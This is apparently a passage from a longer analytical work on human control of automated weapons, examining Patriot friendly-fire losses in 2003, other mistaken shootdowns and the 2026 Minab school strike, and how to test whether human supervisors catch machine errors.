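Military forces use identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognize friendly aircraft. In this radio system, a battery or ship sends an aircraft an electronic challenge, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. The first, a British Tornado, had not answered the challenge. Some Patriot units then added a human check, but a Patriot still destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 eleven days after the first loss.

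A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the screens. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must consent before the battery fires, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic.

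The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. It was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In 30 days it engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in London). It had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system challenged the track and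 got no answer. The crew fired in self-defense, which the rules of engagement allowed them to do without asking anyone outside the battery. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The software had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and the lack of a transponder reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet whose transponder was not working met them.

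Several pieces of information could have corrected the mistake, but none reached the people who needed it. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder had failed. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have set off the cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

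The Patriot crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, which the inquiry considered a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the entire transponder, the codes would not have helped them identify this aircraft.

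The crew had about one minute to act according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The figures may measure different things, such as the time before the supposed missile would arrive and the time the crew took to decide. The crew might have had time for a call over the relay in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

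US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode and kept classifying tracks, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. Units could carry out the order in the middle of a war without new software, and it in effect required operators to approve an engagement rather than just veto one.

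The weakness was in the command that ended the standby. "Ready" sounds like an instruction to prepare, but it was an instruction to fire when the software was in automatic mode and a target was on the screen.

### The F/A-18

On April 2, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary of its investigation, reports that one Patriot battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and decided that it was the missile's target. Each report made the other units more confident. According to the summary, the command center then ordered two missiles launched.

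Hawley's account differs in two respects. The ballistic missile that the system reported did not exist, and the false track was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from battalion headquarters, meant only to prepare the launchers when ordering, "Bring your launchers to ready," but had forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

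Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny" of the available information. Hawley's version is the most convincing, because it explains how a launch could follow from an order that wasn't meant to cause one, and Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents. Central Command's summary may record only the effect of the order. But the Army's full report is classified, so the disagreement remains.

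The two versions call for different remedies. An operator who approves without looking needs better training or more information, while a director who fires by accident needs a separate command for firing. The same remedy applies to the Navy pilot in the STPA example, whose order to launch a dummy missile launched a live one. If Hawley's version is right, IFF might not have prevented the shootdown, because a challenge sent toward a false track could have gone to empty sky even if the F/A-18's transponder was working.

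By every account, a person at headquarters acted before the launch, so the added check was in place but did not prevent it. Nobody has published how many launches at false tracks the standby order prevented, and one failure isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Still, the check depended on the director knowing what the batteries would do next, and nothing in the procedure ensured that the director knew.

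The command center was working from what the two batteries reported, so its apparent third opinion was not independent. The second approver in the harbor has the same problem, because they read from the same incomplete list as the first.

A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, so there was still a chance to prevent the loss after launch. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight, and thinks the launch crew may never have known that they had engaged an aircraft. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary didn't list the violations.

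### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly jets. The Army general in charge of air defense found this unacceptable and asked for the study that Hawley led.

The figure depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 percent of engagements. Relative to friendly flights, the rate was about one loss in 20,500 sorties. But as with the fast boats in the harbor, harmless traffic far outnumbered attackers. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of what Patriot fired at. The Defense Science Board similarly notes that, with some 60 batteries watching all those flights, there were possibly millions of chances for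 one to misjudge a friendly aircraft.

A crew who knew that roughly one in five engagements was against a friendly jet would have had good reason to hesitate, at least when the software reported a single missile and no other attack was under way. Nobody could have known the exact rate before the war, but the Army did have test results that showed misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, crew training never included these results.

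### What the inquiries found

The inquiries mostly agree about the causes but emphasize different ones. The Royal Air Force examined the whole chain of causes behind the Tornado shootdown, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, missing communications, the IFF systems of both the aircraft and the battery, and a return route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

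The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls across the friendly-fire incidents, which also included a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. First, the encrypted form of IFF had performed "very poorly," as it had in many training exercises before the war. Second, Patriot, radar aircraft and ships did not share a single picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone." Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly jets.

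The Army's own board was harsher about the crews' training. In passages that Hawley quotes, it criticized the "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Michael Vane, the general who commissioned the study, had described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team blamed the crews less than the decisions that had put them in this position. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without finding out what those tasks were or whether anyone could do them. The Army had then put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them that the system was right, and they acted accordingly.

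The team made two recommendations:

1. Rethink the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the software, make the final decision to fire.
2. Develop more expert crews, who can question what the system tells them as well as carry out drills.

Hawley, a psychologist, had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything. This is his own recollection, but the Defense Science Board independently reached much the same conclusions.

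### What the Army adopted

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such approval against a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested against one. Patriot shot down no more friendly jets either, but since it fired at nothing, this is no evidence that requiring approval worked.

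Later changes were more selective, as the table shows.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give operators more control over firing | Adopted in part, through a new setting called Weapon Safe |
| Give crews a fuller picture of the airspace | The Army tested a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, and added oversight to the chain of command |
| Make crews more expert | Training now includes cases like those of 2003, but had become little longer by 2017 |
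| Keep people in the job long enough to become experts | Not achieved by 2017 |
| Check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and make the Tornado's cockpit warning cover all failures | The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying this out |

Weapon Safe is the most direct answer to the second shootdown. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, published in Armed Forces Journal, explains that Weapon Safe prevents automatic launches, as standby did, but requires operators to consent explicitly to engaging a particular track. Operators who only want to prepare a launcher no longer have to give a command that might fire it.

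The Army also restricted the automatic mode, but not in a way that would clearly have prevented either loss. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically choose automatic. The rule therefore protects aircraft that the software recognizes as aircraft, but in 2003 the software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. This could provide a further check, though it's not clear how it would work when a missile is seconds away.

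Training changed the least. Instructors began to teach crews how to query the system's classifications, and units could buy extra training equipment. Hawley's team thought the most important reform was a new method of instruction built around repeated practice on difficult cases, but there was little follow-through. During the test that included the Fire Coordination Center, mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent." Hawley reported similar incidents in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

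### Is a poorly trained crew a crew at all?

In 2017, after more than 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system."

This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since even the untrained volunteers in the drone simulation did somewhat better than the machine advising them. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown well, because a director who understood the automatic mode would have known what "ready" would do. Patriot soldiers later ranked incomplete understanding of the system as the problem most likely to harm a mission. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, although in the wrong things, and even an expert would have had trouble recognizing a jet without an IFF reply or a link to the wider air picture.

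In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied failures of four air-defense systems, including Patriot. They concluded that operators need to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's decision. The tactical director did not understand how Patriot selected targets, which training could have corrected. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not understand the situation around them, and training could not have fixed this because their radio was still in transit.

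Hawley has also become less optimistic about the first of the team's recommendations. In the 2017 essay, Hawley writes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and is unsure what adequate training would mean. Hawley still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, when operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

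### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, like Patriot, can fire without human input. In a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy use these similar systems in very different ways.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decision-maker | The system; 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | The crew |
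| Automatic identification | One mode | Separate functions that the crew can switch on one at a time |
| People who identify a track | A small crew in the control station | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can still do it by hand in automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may fail |

Navy doctrine probably would not have saved the Tornado. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews who get no IFF reply should send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short they must assume it is an enemy. A battery with a minute or less and poor communications would have had to make the same assumption. Navy practice might have helped more with the F/A-18, because several people trained to doubt their equipment would have been examining the track, and one of them might have remembered which mode the batteries were in.

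The accident record isn't enough to answer the question, because a fair comparison would need to know how many friendly aircraft each system had watched, how many threats it had faced and how often it had fired. Kahn and colleagues don't give these figures for Aegis. The jobs also differ. A cruiser has a full combat information center and its own commander on board, while a Patriot battery may have a few soldiers and a weak radio link. Aegis has also had disasters, including in 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

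A case from after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison makes doctrine look less decisive. Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, then fired at another and narrowly missed. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet was mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those that Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the carrier's group. The cruiser's commanding officer decided to shoot.

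The incident closely resembled those of 2003. The ship's IFF was failing, and the sailors on duty did not know. Its data link with other units had dropped out repeatedly. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the incident.

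So a service that prefers human decisions lost a jet in much the same way as one that preferred automatic ones. This supports Hawley on training, but it also suggests that a crew with faulty IFF and a poor link to other units is at risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft under either doctrine. The Army's trust in automation probably contributed to the losses of 2003, more clearly to the second than the first, but the missions and crews differ too much to say how much it contributed.

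### Where the checks were missing

The table sets the two losses against the steps of the engagement sequence, with a row for preparation, where several of the problems began.

| Step | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Nobody confirmed after takeoff that the IFF worked, or fitted the missile criteria to Iraq's weapons | Standby relied on a command that could both prepare and fire |
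| Detect | The battery saw a real aircraft but had little of the wider picture | By Hawley's account, the system reported a missile that didn't exist |
| Identify | The crew had a symbol and no IFF reply | Batteries and headquarters reinforced one another's error |
| Decide | The crew had the authority but not the information | The director had the authority but misunderstood the command |
| Fire | The crew launched | A launcher fired once it was ready |
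| Assess | The British summary doesn't discuss an abort | Nobody aborted, although the Army board thought the evidence was there |

The most useful check missing in the Tornado's case was an IFF challenge by a controller after takeoff, far from the Patriot battery. If the transponder had not replied, the controller would have had most of the mission to deal with the problem, and the crew could have returned under the procedure for aircraft without a working transponder. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended such a check for every aircraft. It would have needed no extra time from the Patriot crew, who had at most a minute.

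In the F/A-18 shootdown, the weakest point was the decision to fire, and Weapon Safe strengthened it by requiring consent for a particular track. But an operator using Weapon Safe in April 2003 would still have seen a missile on the screen, and two batteries and a headquarters agreed that it was one. To refuse consent, the operator would have needed evidence from outside the Patriot network, such as a radar aircraft's report that no missile was there. The Defense Science Board found that the links to carry such evidence were "simply not there."

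## Accidents in which people already held the decision

Weapon Safe makes Patriot crews consent to each engagement, but human consent has failed to prevent mistaken attacks elsewhere. People decided to fire the missiles that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a Ukrainian one in 2020, and a person probably approved the American strike that hit an Iranian school in 2026. Most of the cases below are not robot accidents, but they can still show how much protection a person's approval gives when the information behind it is wrong, and whether a further check would have helped. We can't tell from them how often approval prevents a mistaken attack, because cases in which a crew looks again and holds fire are rarely reported.

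### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. Less than eight minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire, not the ship's Aegis system. The rules of engagement allowed him to fire in self-defense, and he turned the firing key.

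Captain Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat, according to *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the report of the official US inquiry. The gunboats took up much of his attention during that time.

The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. But Rogers heard that an F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still at Bandar Abbas. A sailor checked the published schedule and reported no matching flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this oversight partly to the darkness of the room, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's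 late departure.

Someone in the combat center called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it no threat, but that judgment didn't reach Rogers in time.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had misread its data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew. Investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he gave Rogers, but the defense secretary had the resulting censure withdrawn.

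A second approver would probably not have changed the outcome. Rogers told the regional headquarters that he planned to fire, and staff there, who had only the cruiser's description to go on, agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The ship sent warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer.

A person assigned to check the crew's reports against the raw data could have made more difference. The airliner reached about 13,500 feet in under eight minutes, so two altitude readings 30 seconds apart would have differed by roughly 900 feet. There was time for several such comparisons. The display made them harder than they should have been, because it showed altitude as a number and the operator had to work out the trend. Rogers had the authority and enough time to stop, but he had the wrong information, so the gap was in identifying the aircraft, before the decision to fire.

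### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected a counterattack. Its air defenses were on alert, but the airport was still open.

The unit had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the radar. Binnie (2020) reports that the radar was off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away to the west therefore looked like a low-flying target approaching Tehran from the southwest. An aircraft 20 kilometers from the launcher would appear on the screen about 32 kilometers from its real position.

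According to Iran's chronology, the operator had the aircraft on screen for about 45 seconds before launching a missile. The operator tried to report the target to the command center during that time, but the message didn't get through. The procedure did not allow the operator to fire without the center's go-ahead. Iran's final report, quoted by Sawt Beirut International, found that the operator identified the target as hostile and fired "against the procedure planned." The operator fired a second missile about half a minute after the first.

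Other governments have challenged this official Iranian account. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, objected that the final report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions," according to The Star's *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made the shootdown possible, including the open airspace.

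If the Iranian account is right, the rules already required the operator to get a second person's consent, but the launcher could fire without it. A lock that only the command center could release would have saved the airliner. It would also have left the unit defenseless against a real cruise missile whenever its radio failed, and Iran had reason to expect both cruise missiles and jamming that night.

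Two earlier precautions would have been easier. After moving the launcher, the crew could have compared the radar picture with an aircraft leaving a known runway and found the 107-degree error almost at once. Or officials could have closed the airspace for the night, which would have delayed some flights. The Jersey Evening Post describes the report's list of moments when someone could have prevented the shootdown, starting with the failure to reorient the radar. The main gap was in preparation and airspace coordination. A second gap was at the firing decision, where nothing enforced the rule. The command center had the authority to stop the attack but didn't know it was happening.

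### American jets lost to friendly fire in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, has added several cases, though the public evidence is much thinner. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data showing that friendly fire destroyed three US Air Force F-15E jets over Kuwait. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

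The losses are well established, but no public investigation report appears to explain what the people who fired saw, whether the jets answered an IFF challenge, or who approved the shots. Blaming either automation or a careless operator would therefore be a guess.

An inquiry should start with airspace coordination, because one country's forces fired on another's jets. It should also establish why they shot down three aircraft rather than one. If one crew fired at all three, someone who knew that American jets were in the area needed a quick way to order it to stop after the first. If several crews fired separately, they more likely shared a wrong picture of the airspace or lacked the same flight information, as the Patriot units did in 2003. Without those facts, nobody can say whether the failure was in identifying the aircraft, deciding to fire or having the authority to stop.

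Even less is known about an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed*. That establishes friendly fire, but the cause could have been a pilot's mistake, a faulty IFF reply or a wrong track from another unit's radar.

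### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. All reported death tolls are above 150, and most of the dead were children. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and led to a formal investigation. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

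In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without sufficiently verifying it. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and judged the attack indiscriminate and reckless, and therefore a war crime.

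The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026) makes a different criticism in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, arguing that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The legal conclusion is therefore in dispute, but the UN mission and the reported American assessment both point to a failure of target verification.

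Most details of that failure come from unnamed officials. KEYT reports that the US military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, that the intelligence was out of date, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. This differs somewhat from the UN mission's account of a commander at the site, and the two errors would need different checks. A recent satellite photograph might show that a building has become a school, but confirming that a particular officer is inside requires fresh intelligence shortly before the strike.

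More serious allegations are also secondhand. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency." The targeting software reportedly displayed those warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. If either report is right, somebody had the necessary information, but it did not stop the strike.

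### Whether AI played a part

American forces used AI-assisted software in the war, but it has not been established that the software caused this strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. The military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff find targets. According to the newspaper, Anthropic's Claude model works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

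EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but a human had probably made the final decision. He was stating a belief, not reporting the results of an inquiry.

If Maven recommended the site, its software could have mistaken a school for a military building in a recent image, which would be an AI error. But it could also have passed on a database entry that people had written years earlier, in which case a clerk working from the same records would have produced the same target. Even then, AI might have contributed by producing targets faster than people could recheck them. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

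Another approver at the end would have helped only if that person had information from outside the target file. Suppose 1 percent of the entries on a list of 2,000 targets are wrong. An approver who sees only the entries might catch two of the 20 mistakes, while an analyst who compares each site with recent images and public maps might catch 18. At half an hour per site, the comparisons would take 1,000 hours, or ten days for ten analysts working ten-hour shifts. Planners who choose when to attack can make time for this, at least for fixed buildings, but a missile crew with 12 seconds can't.

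The software could also refuse to forward any target with expired evidence until a named analyst renewed that evidence. If CNN's sources are right, warnings already existed, but staff could ignore them. A lock would delay some legitimate strikes, and it would still need spot checks because hurried analysts might renew entries without reviewing them.

Central Command has since moved in this direction by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI verification could work well if the software compares a target with independent sources, but it would add little if the software consulted the same outdated database.

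The Pentagon had also cut some of the staff who might have helped. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that Defense Secretary Hegseth gutted its civilian-harm program in 2025 over the objections of top commanders. Those cuts make a missed check more likely in general, but the program's staff might not have seen this target anyway.

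On present evidence, the main problem at Minab was in the target data, and it arose well before anyone approved the launch. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that reportedly hit the school, can change course in flight, so somebody may have been able to stop the attack after launch. But that person would have had no reason to do so without knowing that the building was a school.

### Who takes the blame

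If the mistake was made that early, it may be unfair to blame the person who approved the attack. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The paper's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

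Public reactions to the Vincennes shootdown partly fit this pattern. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that the sailors were at fault, not the Aegis system that some people had suspected. But a system can work as designed and still have a display that makes it hard to tell that an aircraft is climbing. The Navy didn't make Rogers a scapegoat in practice, however, since the Pentagon cleared the whole crew.

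Flight 752 fits better in who was punished. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people and gave the commander of the missile unit the longest sentence, while the senior officials who kept the airspace open escaped punishment. It fits worse because, if Iran's account is accurate, the operator had real control and was more than a nominal supervisor, having orders not to fire without permission and being able to obey them by doing nothing.

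A useful test is whether another trained person with the same information and time would have done the same thing. If so, punishing the operator will not prevent the next accident. The captain of the Sides is a close comparison, because he judged the same aircraft harmless at the same time. But his crew had a more accurate picture and was not in a gunfight, so his judgment is better evidence that a correct decision was possible than that Rogers was negligent.

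The main reply to Elish is that military force still needs a named decision-maker. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, so somebody must answer for violations. If the difficulty of controlling a complex system excused everybody, commanders would have less reason to insist on better data, and victims' families would have nobody to question. A named person also has a personal reason to refuse to authorize force when the evidence is poor.

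This reply is right, but it doesn't justify blaming whoever was closest to the trigger. Being answerable means having to explain a decision, which is different from deserving punishment for it. Elish's objection is strongest when an organization names only the last person in the chain. It is much weaker if the organization also names the people responsible for the target database, the radar alignment and the display, and gives each of them the power to delay an attack.

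If five people share responsibility for a decision, none of them may end up responsible. Each specific question, such as whether the evidence for a target is still current, should therefore be assigned to a named person. For Minab, "a human made the final call" would identify the last person to approve the strike, but would leave open who last confirmed what the building was, when they did so, and whether the approver could see that date.

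## Testing whether the supervision works

An approver who can see when a target was last confirmed may still approve the attack without looking at the date. A unit can detect this before an accident by giving its approvers some bad targets and counting how many they stop. It should run these tests before a weapon enters service and repeat them afterward, because the supervisor's job often changes once the weapon is in use.

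### Three measures

Testers plant an error by making the robot's software recommend something they know is wrong. For the harbor boat, they could lock the gun and replay video of real craft, labeling some of the fishing boats hostile. They would then record three things:

- **Catch rate:** the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses or stops in time.
- **False refusal rate:** the share of right recommendations that the operator refuses.
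- **Time to intervene:** the time from when the error becomes visible to when the robot stops or changes what it is doing.

Suppose the software recommends firing at 200 craft, of which 140 are attackers and 60 are harmless. The operator refuses to fire on 54 of the harmless craft and 7 of the attackers, which gives a catch rate of 90 percent and a false refusal rate of 5 percent. Testers need both figures, because an operator who refused every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would leave the harbor undefended.

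The override rate, the share of all recommendations that the operator rejects, is the easiest figure to collect in service. A low override rate may mean that the machine is good or that the operator isn't paying attention. In the table, both operators reject only wrong recommendations.

| | Good machine, attentive operator | Poor machine, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
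| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 90 |

Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people who work with AI about how often they override it. The answers will be hard to interpret unless someone also establishes which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Planting errors in the recommendations solves this problem because the testers know the right answers in advance.

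The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that tests of in-the-loop systems focus on whether the display lets people make informed decisions. For on-the-loop systems, testers should check whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds well. Testers should also plant errors that raise no alarm.

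The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. But it sets no minimum for how often users must succeed, and it doesn't yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

### How many errors to plant

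Ten planted errors are too few to show that an operator rarely misses errors, because an operator who misses one in ten would still catch all ten about a third of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators miss fewer than 5 percent of errors, testers need 59 independent planted errors, and the operators have to catch them all.

If the operators miss 5 percent of errors, their chance of catching any one error is 0.95, and their chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8 percent. Because that chance is less than one in 20, testers who see all 59 errors caught can reject a miss rate of 5 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 58 errors, the chance is 5.1 percent, just above that threshold.

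| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate that testers can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 20 | 14% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

To allow one miss and still support the 5 percent claim, the testers need 93 errors. They have to choose the number beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep adding errors until the result looks good enough.

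The errors also have to be independent, which is harder to arrange than having enough of them. Fifty-nine clips of the same fishing boat would mostly test whether the operator recognizes that boat. If six operators judge about ten errors each, the result describes the group, and any one operator could still be missing a quarter of the errors. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the testers thought of. In the harbor, the testers should include a navy launch missing from the friendly list, and give the harbor master an outdated list before a patrol to see whether the earlier check works.

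### Deadlines, lost links and changes of mode

An average response time can hide late decisions. Suppose an operator judges nine craft in 30 seconds each but takes 130 seconds to judge the tenth because the harbor radio is busy. The average is 40 seconds, as the designers assumed. But the operator has only about 105 seconds to judge a single craft, so the tenth decision comes too late. Testers should report how many decisions miss the deadline, and repeat the test with two or three craft at once, radio calls and a tired crew.

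Designers can also be wrong about what people will do with the time. Kahn and colleagues describe three Boeing 737 Max flights on which new software activated when it shouldn't have. Two of the flights crashed. US investigators found that the pilots didn't respond on any of the three flights as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the danger.

A stop command needs its own test, which should run until the gun stops firing, not just until the operator presses the button. If the harbor gun fires ten rounds a second, the operator takes two seconds to react and the link adds a five-second delay, the gun will fire 70 rounds after the target's crew raise their hands. The operator could stop the attack, but probably too late to save anyone. Limiting each approval to a burst of ten rounds would help more than making the stop button easier to press.

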